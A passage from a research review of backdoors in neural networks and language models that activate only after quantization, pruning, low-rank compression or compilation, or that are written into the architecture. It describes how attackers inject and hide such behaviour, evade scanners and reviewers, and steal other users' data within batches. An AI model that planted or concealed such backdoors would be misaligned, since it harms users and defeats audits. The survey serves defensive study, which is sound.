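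The exact method fails on k-quants because no single weight sets the scale. A k-quant divides the weights into groups of 256 and each group into blocks of 16 or 32. For each block, the program tries several scales and keeps the one with the smallest total rounding error. It then rounds the scales. Every weight in the block affects this search, so changing one can change the best scale and how all the others are rounded. Freezing the largest weight no longer helps, and calculating exact intervals is infeasible.

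Egashira and colleagues settled for intervals that usually keep the quantized weights unchanged. They quantized the malicious model and allowed each weight to move only toward its own quantized value. If a weight is 0.30 and its quantized version is 0.33, the repair may place it anywhere between the two. This reduces the rounding error, so the old rounding will probably still be the best choice. They also froze the largest and smallest weights in each block, along with the blocks that determine how the program rounds the scales. This left 75% to 82% of the weights free to move. In their checks, about 80% of the weights kept the same quantized value after repair.

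That was enough to preserve the bad behavior, but the effect depended heavily on the freezing. When Llama 3.1 8B was quantized to a 5-bit format, it mentioned McDonald's in 84.6% of answers if the researchers had frozen both sets of weights, and in 1.7% if they had frozen no weights.

Targeting several formats at once can leave some weights unable to move. If a weight of 0.30 becomes 0.33 in one format and 0.28 in another, it would have to move up for the first and down for the second. Egashira and colleagues therefore widened the narrower intervals a little on both sides, accepting that more weights might round differently. With this change, a single version of Llama 3.1 8B worked against nine formats with between 2 and 6 bits. All its code passed the security test at full precision, but between 11% and 44% did after quantization, depending on the format. The refusal rate rose from 1.6%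 to between 21% and 32%, and mentions of McDonald's rose from 0.9% to between 24% and 86%.

They also tried the method on two quantizers outside the GGUF family, using a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. HQQ, like the k-quants, uses only the weights. GPTQ also uses sample text to round the weights in a way that changes the layers' outputs as little as possible. The share of secure code fell from 88.4% to 13.0% under HQQ and from 96.0% to 42.6% under GPTQ. Brand insertion barely worked on either, with rates of 1.3% and 1.1%, compared with 40.2% for a GGUF format. The comparison did not include AWQ, another popular method that uses sample data. The researchers had not adapted the attack to GPTQ or HQQ, so these results are a lower limit on what an attacker could do.

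K-quants also bring a third party into the attack, because users often download a version that somebody else has converted. A volunteer who converts the attacker's model and uploads the result would unknowingly distribute a malicious model. The user would never handle the full-precision weights, and an audit of those weights would provide even weaker evidence about the downloaded file.

### Pushing the two answers apart

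Early in 2026, Song and colleagues returned to the simple quantizers and changed how the attacker trains the model. In the 2024 attack, the attacker trains the model on bad answers during injection and on good answers during repair. Song and colleagues instead pair a good and a bad answer to each request in both stages, and train the model to prefer one over the other by a wide margin.

Let H be the model's error on the harmful answer, which is low when the model is likely to give it, and let B be the error on the benign answer. Leaving out some constants, the injection stage tries to reduce

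max(0, H − B + m),

where m is the required margin. This is zero once B exceeds H by at least m. The attacker adds a penalty that grows with H, because the margin alone can also be satisfied by a model that gives neither answer. The repair stage swaps H and B and keeps the weights inside the intervals from the 2024 attack.

After quantization, Llama 3.2 3B refused in 18% to 25% of its answers with the 2024 method and in 63% to 73% with the new one. For advertising, the rates were 23% to 25% with the 2024 method and 69% to 76% with the new one. Neither behavior appeared at full precision with the new method. In a third test, the attacker wanted the quantized model to comply with harmful requests. It did so 82% to 89% of the time with the 2024 method and 94% to 96% with the new one. That test counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so some of the successes may have been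 useless.

The gain almost certainly comes from the injection stage, because repair cannot change the quantized model as long as it keeps every weight inside its interval. Consistent with this, Song and colleagues found that Q-Misalign, a 2025 attack that contrasts good and bad answers only during repair, inserted advertisements about as often as the 2024 method did.

They repeated some experiments with the same injection objective but different repair objectives. The repair objective should not, in theory, affect the quantized model, but one set of success rates under FP4 still ranged from 33% to 45%. Differences of about ten points in this work may therefore be due to chance, but the improvements in refusals and advertising are much larger.

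The attack needs little computation. Preparing a model with a billion weights took just over seven minutes on eight data-center GPUs, with one pass through the training data in each stage.

### Friend and foe in translation

The earlier attacks all used language models that continue a text from left to right. In August 2026, Dardini and colleagues applied the three stages to two translation models, NLLB-200 and M2M100, which instead use one part to read the original sentence and another to write the translation. Each model has just over a billion weights. The imagined victim is a military unit that tests a model at full precision and then quantizes it to fit on a handheld device.

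During injection, the models learned to swap friend and enemy when translating radio messages from English to Ukrainian, so a report of an enemy at certain map coordinates became a report of an ally there. The repair then taught them the correct translations. The table shows how often they swapped the terms in 1,000 test messages, along with their BLEU scores on a general translation test. BLEU measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

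| Model | Form | Friend-foe terms inverted | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | Full precision | 0% | 22.87 |
| NLLB-200 | LLM.int8() | 55.96% | 17.32 |
| NLLB-200 | NF4 | 82.27% | 17.17 |
| M2M100 | Full precision | 0% | 33.42 |
| M2M100 | LLM.int8() | 83.32% | 27.13 |
| M2M100 | NF4 | 85.02% | 31.30 |

BLEU fell by about 6 points in three of the four cases and by about 2 in the other. These drops are between the repaired model and its quantized versions, although Dardini and colleagues discuss a loss of 5 to 6 points as though it arose at full precision. They give no scores for untampered models after quantization, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from the attack. A user who measured translation quality after quantizing might notice a drop without suspecting its cause.

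These inversion rates are weak evidence of how the models would behave on real radio traffic. A language model wrote the training messages from templates and produced the test messages in the same way, with new call signs and coordinates. Such regular sentences probably make the swap easier to learn, as Dardini and colleagues acknowledge. They also ran each experiment only once.

A second experiment, on political summaries, is harder to interpret. The researchers trained two small models on right-wing answers, then repaired them with left-wing ones. After quantization, the models' summaries scored 0.22 to 0.33 further right than before on a classifier's scale of political slant, which runs from 0 to 1. The repaired models may have leaned left before quantization, so part of this shift could be a return to the middle.

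### Pruning and low-rank compression

An attacker can exploit pruning, which sets some weights to zero, without calculating any intervals. Suppose a unit fires when its total exceeds 0.2. One large weight contributes 0.5, and ten small weights of −0.04 bring the total down to 0.1, so the unit does not fire. Pruning the smallest weights removes those ten, so the total returns to 0.5 and the unit fires.

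In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) used this principle to attack the three pruning methods available for vLLM. All three score each weight and remove those with the lowest scores. Magnitude pruning uses the weight's absolute value. Wanda multiplies this value by the typical size of the weight's input, measured on sample text. SparseGPT uses a related score, but also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for those it removed.

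The attacker first estimates the pruning scores on the original model. During injection, the attacker changes only high-scoring weights, which pruning will probably keep. During repair, the attacker changes only the 1% to 5% of weights with the lowest scores. The three pruning methods produce similar scores, so the attacker does not need to know which one the user will choose. In most cases, pruning removed more than 99% of the weights changed during repair.

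The table shows attack success rates for three behaviors. The percentage after each method's name is the share of weights removed.

| Behavior | Model | Unpruned | Magnitude, 20% | Wanda, 50% | SparseGPT, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | Qwen2.5-7B | 9.3% | 95.7% | 93.0% | 86.7% |
| Complying with harmful requests | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 36.0% |
| Complying with harmful requests | OLMo-2-7B | 3.0% | 94.3% | 80.7% | 89.3% |
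| Refusing harmless requests | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.1% | 93.9% | 98.4% | 67.8% |
| Refusing harmless requests | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 78.3% |
| Refusing harmless requests | OLMo-2-7B | 2.1% | 92.7% | 97.2% | 98.7% |
| Mentioning McDonald's | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 92.2% | 99.5% | 62.1% |
| Mentioning McDonald's | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1% | 94.3% | 98.8% | 34.0% |
| Mentioning McDonald's | OLMo-2-7B | 0.9% | 61.5% | 96.6% | 53.2% |

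The attack was weakest against SparseGPT, probably because its adjustments partly restore what the pruning removed. Some hardware runs faster if exactly two of every four neighboring weights are zero. When SparseGPT pruned Llama 3.1 8B in this pattern, the attacked model complied with 19.3% of harmful requests, hardly more than the 18.7% for an untampered model pruned the same way. Mentions of McDonald's rose only to 4.7%. In other cases the bad behavior survived further compression. When the researchers pruned a Qwen model and then quantized it, the attack's success rates were 85% to 128% of those after pruning alone.

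Low-rank compression breaks a table of weights down into a sum of simple patterns, ordered by size, and discards the smallest. Evans and Tanner trained image classifiers jointly, as Hong and colleagues had done, so that this compression would activate the backdoor. The last layer of a VGG16 network for CIFAR-10 consists of ten such patterns. With all ten, the trigger produced the attacker's class 10.1% of the time, about chance. When compression kept only eight, the rate rose to 96.2%, while accuracy on clean images stayed at about 85%.

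Results were much less clean on Phi-2 trained to answer questions about a text. The trigger already worked 45.5% of the time before compression and 86.0% after. In a version of the attack designed for pruning, the trigger's success rate rose from 32.0% to 99.3% when a fifth of the weights were removed, but accuracy on clean questions dropped from 90.0% to 64.5%. An auditor might have found either backdoor at full precision, and a user would probably have noticed the loss of accuracy. Joint training may be part of the reason. The attack by Egashira and colleagues, which injects the behavior and repairs the model in separate steps, left far less of the behavior visible in models of similar or larger size.

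### Guessing the quantizer

Dardini and colleagues measured how much the attack weakens when the attacker guesses the user's quantizer wrong. They prepared their translation models for 8-bit quantization only, then quantized them to three 4-bit formats. NLLB-200 inverted 84.0% of the friend-foe terms with the intended quantizer, 46.3% under NF4 and 5.1% under the two other 4-bit formats. M2M100's rate fell from 86.4% to between 5% and 6% under all three. In the political models, the shift to the right disappeared almost entirely.

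Some of this failure may have occurred because M2M100 translated too badly under NF4 to carry out the swap. It scored only 8.6 BLEU on a test of neutral sentences, against 35.4 for NLLB-200. Transfer also depends on how the attacker does the repair. When Dardini and colleagues excluded some parts of NLLB-200 from the repair, the rate under NF4 rose to 71.8%, though the same change did little for M2M100.

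Hong and colleagues had seen a similar dependence in image classifiers. An attack prepared for a quantizer with a separate scale for each filter also worked when the user chose one scale per layer, but the reverse failed. Another quantizer, which picks its scales to minimize rounding error, cut one backdoor's success rate at 8 bits from 99% to 25%.

These failures concern attackers who prepared for only one method. Egashira and colleagues used overlapping intervals to cover three simple quantizers or nine GGUF formats with one model, and an attacker can get all of these tools and test a model on them before publishing it. Wrongly guessing the user's method is therefore a serious obstacle mainly when the user chooses an unusual method, or one such as GPTQ or SparseGPT that uses sample data to correct its own errors.

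### Testing the model that runs

All these attacks depend on the user not repeating the security tests after compression. Tian and colleagues recommended such tests in 2021, and Dardini and colleagues note that testing the quantized models would have exposed the malicious behavior in all their experiments. A tester would notice within minutes that a model mentions McDonald's in most of its answers.

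However, a test reveals the malicious behavior only if it triggers and measures that behavior. Writing insecure code does not lower a model's score on programming problems, and swapping "friend" and "enemy" changes only a few words in a translation. The backdoors in the image classifiers from 2021 also needed a trigger pattern, which ordinary test pictures lack. An attacker could similarly add a secret trigger phrase to a language model, but would then have to get that phrase into the user's input.

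People skip these tests for practical reasons. Ma and colleagues argue that an inspector would rather check one full-precision model than every version made from it, and a popular model may exist in a dozen quantized forms. In 2024, Egashira and colleagues wrote that popular model-sharing sites did not thoroughly test how their models behaved after quantization.

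## Experiments with backdoors written into the architecture

Retraining from scratch on clean data removes any backdoor that depends on the attacker's weights, including those that activate only when the model is compiled or quantized, but it leaves the architecture unchanged. Bober-Irizar and colleagues tried to design an architecture that would make a network react to a trigger regardless of the weights it later learned.

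### A detector without weights

The experiments began with AlexNet, an early image classifier, adapted to small pictures. A pooling step between AlexNet's last convolution and first fully connected layer averages the network's internal values down to a 6-by-6 grid. The malicious version also searches the original image for the trigger and adds the result to these averages. If the result is near zero, the network works as usual, but a very large result swamps the values that the remaining layers need to recognize the picture.

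The attacker does not know what weights the victim will train, so they cannot predict what the trigger will look like after several convolutions. The detector therefore has to read the original image, and it uses only fixed arithmetic.

Its trigger is a 3-by-3 checkerboard of black and white pixels in a corner of the image. (An earlier version looked for nine white pixels, which ordinary photos also contain.) Let p be the brightness of a pixel, from −1 for black to 1 for white. For each 3-by-3 patch, the detector computes

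A = avg[(eᵝᵖ − δ)ᵅ] × avg[(e⁻ᵝᵖ − δ)ᵅ],

where each average covers the nine pixels. The first average is large if the patch contains white pixels, and the second is large if it contains black ones. Take β = 1, δ = 1 and α = 10, the constants from the earlier version. A white pixel then contributes (e − 1)¹⁰, or about 224, to the first average and (1/e − 1)¹⁰, or about 0.01, to the second. A black pixel does the reverse, and a mid-gray pixel contributes nothing to either. This gives:

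- for a checkerboard with five white and four black pixels, 124.7 × 99.7, or about 12,400
- for an all-white patch, 224 × 0.01, or about 2.3
- for a mid-gray patch, 0

The high power makes the detector very sensitive to contrast. A checkerboard with brightness values of 0.8 and −0.8 scores only about 14. But the score doesn't depend on how the pixels are arranged, so a sharp edge with six pure white pixels on one side and three pure black ones on the other scores about 11,200. Printed text in a picture could therefore trigger the detector by accident.

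### Direct use, fine-tuning and retraining

Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared their attack with BadNets and with a handcrafted backdoor, in which the attacker directly edits a trained network's weights. To test direct use, they trained 50 models on CIFAR-10 for each attack and kept the best result, as an attacker could. The aim was to cause any mistake, so low accuracy on triggered images means the attack worked.

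| Attack | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| BadNets | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Handcrafted weights | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Architecture | 80.2% | 10.0% |

BadNets and the architectural backdoor both reduced accuracy roughly to chance, but the architectural one cost slightly more accuracy on clean images.

The attacks performed differently once the victim changed the weights. In the fine-tuning test, the attacker supplied a classifier for German traffic signs, and the victim fine-tuned it on a smaller set of Belgian ones. One pass through the Belgian images removed the handcrafted backdoor, and further passes gradually weakened the BadNets backdoor, but the architectural backdoor kept working throughout.

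Retraining from scratch on the faces of twelve celebrities eliminated both backdoors in the weights. The architectural backdoor still cut accuracy by a factor of about eight, to the level of random guessing, when the checkerboard was present, and it modestly lowered accuracy on clean photos. One of the retrained networks identified everyone as Will Smith when shown the checkerboard.

### Why training leaves it in place

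Training changes a weight only if the change would affect the error on some training example. Suppose a trainable weight multiplies the detector's signal s, and g measures how strongly the error depends on the product. The gradient for that weight is g × s. If s is zero for every training image, the gradient is also zero and does nothing to weaken the backdoor. If ordinary images trigger the detector, the network can learn to cancel the signal, for example by computing the same signal with other weights and subtracting it. Bober-Irizar and colleagues saw this happen with some of their designs.

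They conclude that a dependable architectural backdoor needs a path from the image to the output with no trainable weights on it. Their own design lacks such a path, because the signal enters before the fully connected layers, which the victim trains. The backdoor probably survives training because the detector outputs almost nothing on ordinary images. The later layers also receive the signal through the same values that carry information about the picture, so they can't simply discard those values.

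These trainable layers also prevent the attacker from choosing which wrong answer the model gives. The signal reaches every class through weights that start out random, and the architecture treats all the classes alike, so the class that benefits most from the signal depends on the training run. During the fine-tuning on Belgian signs, the favored class occasionally changed.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues also tried to find a backdoored architecture automatically. They modified DARTS, a method that learns a network's connections along with its weights, to favor architectures that did worse on triggered images of handwritten digits than on clean ones. The search found a difference in performance, but it was too small to change many predictions, and further training erased it within a few passes through the data. The only backdoors that lasted relied on pixel values that real images never contain.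 The researchers suspect that DARTS has too few kinds of connection to choose from.

### Arbitrary triggers and a chosen answer

Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, overcame the main limits of this design by building detectors from logic gates. A NAND gate takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 only if both are 1. A network can compute it with ordinary arithmetic:

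NAND(a, b) = sign((1 − a) + (1 − b)),

where sign gives 0 for zero and 1 for any positive number. Combinations of NAND gates can compute any yes-or-no function, so they can check for any exact pattern, and they have no weights for training to change. (By the time of this work, Pang and colleagues had also found architectural backdoors through automated search, Langford and colleagues note.)

The added code can force a chosen class by changing the model's final scores. Suppose the scores for three classes are 2, 5 and 3, and the attacker wants the first class. The code subtracts the highest score from all three, which gives −3, 0 and −2 and leaves the ranking unchanged. If the trigger is present, the code then adds 4 (1 minus the new lowest score) to the first class, which raises its score to 1, while no other class can be above 0. The same steps work for any scores, and so for any weights.

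This proves that retraining cannot remove the backdoor, whereas the 2022 design was shown to survive retraining only by experiment. The proof covers new weights but not new layers that the victim might add after the altered output. It also guarantees only the position of the winning class in the list. Victims who train on their own data decide which class that position represents, and the attacker may not know their choice.

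Langford and colleagues then trained backdoored and ordinary networks from the same random starting point. The resulting weights were bit-for-bit identical because the detector never fired during training. This is the clearest case of a backdoor that inspecting the weights cannot reveal. An attacker can also add such a detector to an already trained network without reducing its accuracy.

The researchers sorted architectural backdoors into twelve types. The detector may use fixed constants or be built from operations alone. Its signal may travel along a separate path, share the network's normal path, or alternate between the two. The attacker may want the network to output a chosen class or to make any mistake. All twelve types had a 100% attack success rate on CIFAR-10 and no effect on clean accuracy. The table shows how much they slowed the network and how many lines of code they added.

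| Signal path | Goal | Extra time, operations only | Extra time, with constants | Extra lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Chosen class | 6.0% | 4.6% | 7 or 8 |
| Separate | Any mistake | 5.4% | 4.3% | 6 or 9 |
| Shared | Chosen class | 11,380% | 4.5% | Over 100 |
| Shared | Any mistake | 3.5% | 4.4% | 6 or 8 |
| Alternating | Chosen class | 7.7% | 6.2% | 20 or 16 |
| Alternating | Any mistake | 8.0% | 6.4% | 22 or 15 |

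One type of backdoor is useless in practice because it makes the network more than a hundred times slower. Most of the others need so few lines of code that reviewers often overlook them, as Langford and colleagues found in a small study. All the performance tests used the checkerboard trigger, so the claim about arbitrary triggers is based on how the backdoors are constructed, not on tests of many patterns.

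### Editing a finished graph

In 2024, HiddenLayer, a company that sells a scanner for malicious models, announced a technique called ShadowLogic. It adds a detector and an alternative output to the computation graph of a finished model, much as DeepPayload had done with models in phone apps. HiddenLayer worked with ONNX files, which store the graph and the weights together.

The announcement is a vendor's report of demonstrations, with no measured success rates. One altered classifier labeled eleven test pictures as a tench, a type of fish, when they contained a red square. An altered object detector stopped reporting people whenever the scene also contained a cup, and the language model Phi-3 produced a fixed sentence after a secret word. In another demonstration, the classifier labeled German shepherds as Pomeranians without any added mark. An ordinary accuracy test with enough pictures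 of German shepherds would expose that version.

HiddenLayer stated that these backdoors persist through fine-tuning but reported no test of this. Childress and colleagues write that ShadowLogic survived full retraining on ImageNet, but HiddenLayer's announcement does not report that either. HiddenLayer published a small test a year later in *Persistent Backdoors* (Ring and Divyanshu, 2025). Ring and Divyanshu trained a classifier to tell whether a picture contains a person, then asked ChatGPT to write a version of the classifier's architecture that answers "no person" when there is a red square in the corner. For comparison, they planted a backdoor with the same trigger in the weights by fine-tuning on mislabeled pictures. They then fine-tuned both networks on clean data.

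| Model | Accuracy, clean images | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| Architecture | 76.8% | 100% |
| Architecture, after clean fine-tuning | 77.4% | 100% |
| Weights | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Weights, after clean fine-tuning | 77.3% | 35.7% |

Fine-tuning completely removed the backdoor from the weights, since 35.7% is no higher than the rate for the untouched network. The architectural backdoor also kept working after conversion to ONNX and to TensorRT, Nvidia's format for fast execution. But the comparison is skewed in ShadowLogic's favor because the backdoor in the weights, unlike the original BadNets backdoors, was weak from the start and reduced accuracy by nine percentage points.

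Better-designed backdoors in weights are harder to remove. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that typical attacks on language models lose 50% to 70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of fine-tuning, but presents one built so that later fine-tuning reinforces it. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor that leaks a model's hidden instructions still worked about 40% of the time after the researchers fine-tuned the model to sort news articles. Architectural backdoors are therefore less distinctive in surviving fine-tuning than the 2022 results suggested, though their ability to survive a complete replacement of the weights still clearly sets them apart.

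### Steering larger models

Few people who download a large language model can afford to retrain it from scratch, so an attacker has less need for a backdoor that works with any weights. Recent attacks on such models combine a fixed detector with a vector calculated from the published weights. They build on Arditi and colleagues' finding that a chat model's refusals depend largely on one direction in its internal state. Moving the state along this direction makes the model more or less likely to refuse.

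Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, applied the idea to models that handle both text and images. Let h be the model's internal state at one layer, and let T be 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The altered layer passes on

h + T × s, where s = λ(μ_A − μ_B).

Here μ_A is the average state for prompts that produce the behavior the attacker wants, μ_B is the average for ordinary prompts, and λ sets the strength of the added term, which is zero if the trigger is absent. Just 32 pairs of prompts were enough to obtain a vector for refusal.

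With the trigger, Qwen3-VL refused every harmless question about a picture, and LLaVA refused at least 98.7%. Other vectors made the two models call nearly every car a BMW, or answer "No" when asked whether a harmful picture was harmful. The last attack had a 100% success rate, but Briglia and colleagues tested it only on harmful pictures, so a model that answered "No" to everything would also have scored 100%. Accuracy without the trigger stayed the same in all these tests.

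The researchers also altered the parts of three image generators that read the prompt. They generated pictures from ordinary captions and had another model check them for violence. The share of pictures containing violence rose from almost zero to 27% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 52% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 91% for FLUX. In an image search model, the attack raised the share of top results showing women from 15% to 65%. It also made the search less accurate, reducing the share of searches that put the correct picture first from 35% to 12%.

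Some of the triggers would be poor choices for a real attack. The refusal tests used the word "image", which people often use when they ask about a picture, so an auditor would probably type it within minutes and see the model refuse. The trigger for the image generators was much better hidden because it was the word "of" written with a Cyrillic "о", which looks the same as the Latin letter.

HiddenLayer's *ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) had already used a similar vector to suppress refusals. Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B initially complied with none of the harmful requests tested. With the altered graph and the trigger phrase, Phi-3 complied with 62% and Llama with 70%. The change added about 1.2% to the running time. Anyone who has the model file can weaken its refusals directly, so this backdoor matters mainly when someone else runs the model as a service and relies on those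 refusals. HiddenLayer's *Agentic ShadowLogic* describes a related edit to Phi-4 that intercepts web addresses as the model writes instructions for outside tools.

These attacks lack some of the properties that made the earlier ones unusual. Briglia and colleagues point out that fine-tuning cannot change the detector. But it can change what the vector does, because the vector was calculated for particular weights. After retraining from scratch, the same vector would point in an arbitrary direction. Schulz and colleagues did not test their backdoor after any fine-tuning and say only that survival is plausible. The vector also has to be stored. Briglia and colleagues save it alongside the weights, so an auditor could notice an extra entry by comparing the file's list of tables with the original model's.

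### Reading and changing other users' answers

In all these attacks, the trigger affects only the answer to the input that contains it. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) presents backdoors that affect other users' answers. When a service processes several users' requests in one batch, the model should compute each answer without using the other requests. The altered architecture copies or mixes data between requests when one of them contains the trigger.

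The attacker first gets the service to adopt the altered model, then sends it requests like any other user. There are three versions of the attack:

- "Get" copies the victim's output into the attacker's row. The victim still receives the normal answer and sees nothing wrong.
- "Set" copies the attacker's output into the victim's row, so the victim receives text that the attacker chose.
- "Steer" changes the model's internal values for the victim's request, to push the answer in a chosen direction.

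In a language model, the detector looks for the trigger in the key cache, which stores information about earlier tokens. It can therefore still detect the trigger while the model writes the rest of the answer. Küchler and colleagues did not measure success rates for "get" and "set", because copying a row always works once the trigger has activated the backdoor.

Neither of these can recover the victim's original question, because the model has already processed it by the time the detector fires. Steering can get around this by making the model repeat the question in its answer, which the attacker could presumably then copy. To find the steering change, the researchers fine-tuned one or two layers on 100 short texts with the desired answers and stored the resulting weight changes. The table shows success rates for the best choice of layers, with the unmodified model's rate in brackets.

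| Aim | Gemma 2B | Qwen2-VL 2B | Apertus 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the user's question | 93% (8%) | 100% (6%) | 99% (5%) |
| Refuse to help | 100% (0%) | 100% (29%) | 100% (11%) |
| Threaten to report the user | 99% (2%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

The results depend heavily on which layer is chosen. Threats appeared in 99% of Gemma's answers with one choice of layer and in 3% with some others. An attacker can try every layer before publishing the model, so this dependence is only a minor obstacle.

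The attacker does not control which requests the service batches together, so targeting a particular person is hard. Someone who wanted to collect private text or send phishing messages could still attack whichever users happened to share a batch. An auditor who tests the model with one request at a time cannot observe the attack, even with the right trigger, because the batch has no second row to copy.

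### How the architecture reaches the victim

These attacks all work only if the victim runs the attacker's version of the architecture. Langford and colleagues describe three common habits that make this possible: loading a ready-made architecture from a model hub, copying a definition from GitHub into a project, and downloading a trained model along with its code. People seldom edit the architecture, because small changes can hurt performance. Popular architectures also have several slightly different versions, so an unfamiliar line may not look suspicious.

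For newer models, Briglia and colleagues note that Hugging Face's software can run architecture code supplied by a model's publisher. Users have to switch this option on, but well-known models from Microsoft and Salesforce also require it, so needing it is only a weak warning sign. An attacker could also publish a supposedly faster version of a popular model as a software package, which other projects might then install automatically. The researchers demonstrated the loading step with a private copy of LLaVA, but did not test whether strangers would download such a model. The backdoor would not run if a user loaded the same weights with the official architecture code.

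Küchler and colleagues think code review might deter a dishonest employee at a leading AI company. They consider third parties who convert models to formats such as ONNX or share fine-tuned versions to be the larger risk. Users expect a converted file to contain its own graph, so an attacker who converts models would not need to persuade anyone to adopt unfamiliar code.

Custom architecture code that runs on the victim's computer could steal files or passwords directly, so an attacker might not need a backdoor in the model. Langford and colleagues avoid this objection by assuming that the victim runs the model in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the computer, and exports it as a computation graph before deployment. Under those conditions, ordinary malicious code would achieve little, but a few extra operations in the graph would still run every time someone used the model.

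## Tests of scanners and human reviewers

An auditor can look for a backdoor by running a scanner, a program that tests a model for signs of one, or by asking people to read the code. Researchers have tried both on several of these attacks, and the results depended heavily on which version of the model they examined.

### Four scanners for image classifiers

Chen and colleagues ran four scanners on their DcL-BD models, whose backdoor works only after compilation. Each scanner relies on a side effect that ordinary backdoors in weights tend to have.

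- Neural Cleanse searches, for every class, for the smallest pattern that moves images from the other classes into it. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, that pattern may be a trigger.
- MM-BD doesn't assume that the trigger is small. For every class, it searches for an input that raises the class's score as far as possible above the others. The input need not look like a real picture. A backdoor tends to make this lead unusually large for the attacker's class.
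- SCAn compares the internal values that the network computes for many images it puts in the same class. If the values form two distinct groups, one group may consist of triggered images.
- STRIP tests inputs as they arrive. It blends each image with several others and checks whether the prediction changes. A normal prediction usually does, but a strong trigger keeps producing the same class.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues scanned untampered models and models with BELT, a backdoor in the weights. Neural Cleanse, SCAn and MM-BD gave the uncompiled DcL-BD models about the same scores as the untampered ones, and rated the BELT models as more suspicious. The BELT result shows that these scanners could detect a backdoor in networks of this kind.

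Two details weaken the evidence. Chen and colleagues describe SCAn as a check for anomalies in saturation and contrast, which doesn't match the statistical method in the paper they cite, so it is unclear which test they ran. They also report that STRIP separated triggered from clean inputs in the untampered and DcL-BD models but not in the BELT models. Such a separation normally indicates a backdoor, so the sentence may state the result backwards.

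### A correct result about the wrong program

The scanners' results were correct for the uncompiled DcL-BD models, in which the patch had no effect beyond chance. A longer search with Neural Cleanse would not have helped, because there was no shortcut to find. It is a mistake to treat these results as evidence about the compiled program.

Scanning the compiled program instead is difficult. Neural Cleanse and MM-BD guide their searches with gradients, which compiled programs usually can't provide. SCAn needs internal values, which a single block of machine code does not expose. STRIP needs only the program's outputs, so it could run on the compiled version, but it would have nothing to detect until someone submitted an image with the trigger.

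Quantized models are easier to scan because a program can convert the rounded weights back into ordinary numbers and compute gradients from them. But scanning only the full-precision version has the same problem as with DcL-BD. Ma and colleagues, for example, retrained their full-precision networks to ignore the trigger, so a search for it there would have little to find.

Neural Cleanse failed to detect the backdoor inserted by QuRA, a malicious quantizer, even in the quantized model, once the researchers had adapted the trigger to evade that scanner. Scanning the quantized model is therefore enough only against attackers who have not prepared for the scanner.

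### Where each attack becomes visible

Clifford and colleagues' chart of 24 inspection points helps to separate these problems. Its stages also apply to the several attacks that came after it. The table shows where the malicious part of each attack first exists and where the backdoor first works.

| Attack | Malicious part first exists in | Backdoor first works in |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Training data | Trained model |
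| Architectural backdoor | Architecture code | Any running version |
| Weights crafted for a quantizer | Trained weights | Quantized model |
| QuRA | Quantizer's code | Quantized model |
| DcL-BD | Trained weights | Compiled program |
| Hardware-triggered backdoor | Trained weights | Program on the chosen GPU |
| ImpNet | Compiler's code | Compiled program |

The chart has an inspection point for the compiler's source code but not for the quantizer's, so an auditor following it would first encounter QuRA in the quantized weights.

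Weights crafted for a quantizer, a compiler or a GPU are in the published file but cause no malicious behavior there, so an auditor would have to recognize them by their values alone. That is hard with DcL-BD because its guard bias is one number among many and only keeps a unit inactive, and ordinary networks often contain inactive units too.

Testing the compiled program helps less with ImpNet. The backdoor works in that program, but its image trigger is far too hard to guess, so test images will not reveal it and someone would have to read the code.

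### Reading a compiled program

Clifford and colleagues used their infected compiler to turn a copy of BERT into machine code for an ordinary PC processor. They then examined it with Ghidra, a US National Security Agency program that translates machine code into a more readable form. The top level of the translated code looked the same as in a clean version. One function below it called three extra functions to check for the trigger, which added about 600 lines to its 12,000. The whole model ran to tens of thousands of lines.

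The names of the extra functions gave a hint, since one included the term "sliding window". But Ghidra could not recover the names of 114 other functions in the program, and an attacker who distributes a compiled model could remove the remaining names. Clifford and colleagues concluded that someone who already knew the precise attack could find it, but that detection was otherwise intractable. They knew what they had inserted. A user who suspects the compiler doesn't, and can't trust it to produce a clean version for comparison.

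Clifford and colleagues also considered checking the compiler itself. Automatic source code analyzers look for errors such as unsafe use of memory, and ImpNet contains none. Metamorphic testing changes a model in ways that should not affect its answers, then checks that the compiled versions still give the same answers. It would miss ImpNet because the test inputs would lack the trigger. They argued these points without running the tools. In their view, only a person reading the compiler line by line would find the added code, and few teams do that.

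### Two studies of human reviewers

Architectural backdoors should be the easiest to find by reading code, because the attacker has to put them in code that the victim downloads. Langford and colleagues tested this with eleven people from a university computer science department: five undergraduates, one graduate and five PhD candidates. Childress and colleagues later called them professional reviewers, which is misleading.

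The researchers wrote backdoored versions of six well-known image classifiers and designed the backdoors to be hard to spot. In the first part of the study, participants did not know that any code might be malicious. They looked at two architectures for a minute each and chose the one they preferred. In 36 comparisons, one of the two had a backdoor, and participants chose the backdoored architecture 12 times (33%).

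This figure is weak evidence of whether people avoid backdoors, because each pair contained two different architectures. All seven people who saw the backdoored MobileNetV2 next to a clean MNASNet chose MNASNet, but the ten who compared two clean architectures, ViT and MobileNetV3, were also unanimous, choosing ViT. Participants explained their choices mainly by familiarity, simplicity and coding style. The few who noticed a backdoor dismissed it quickly.

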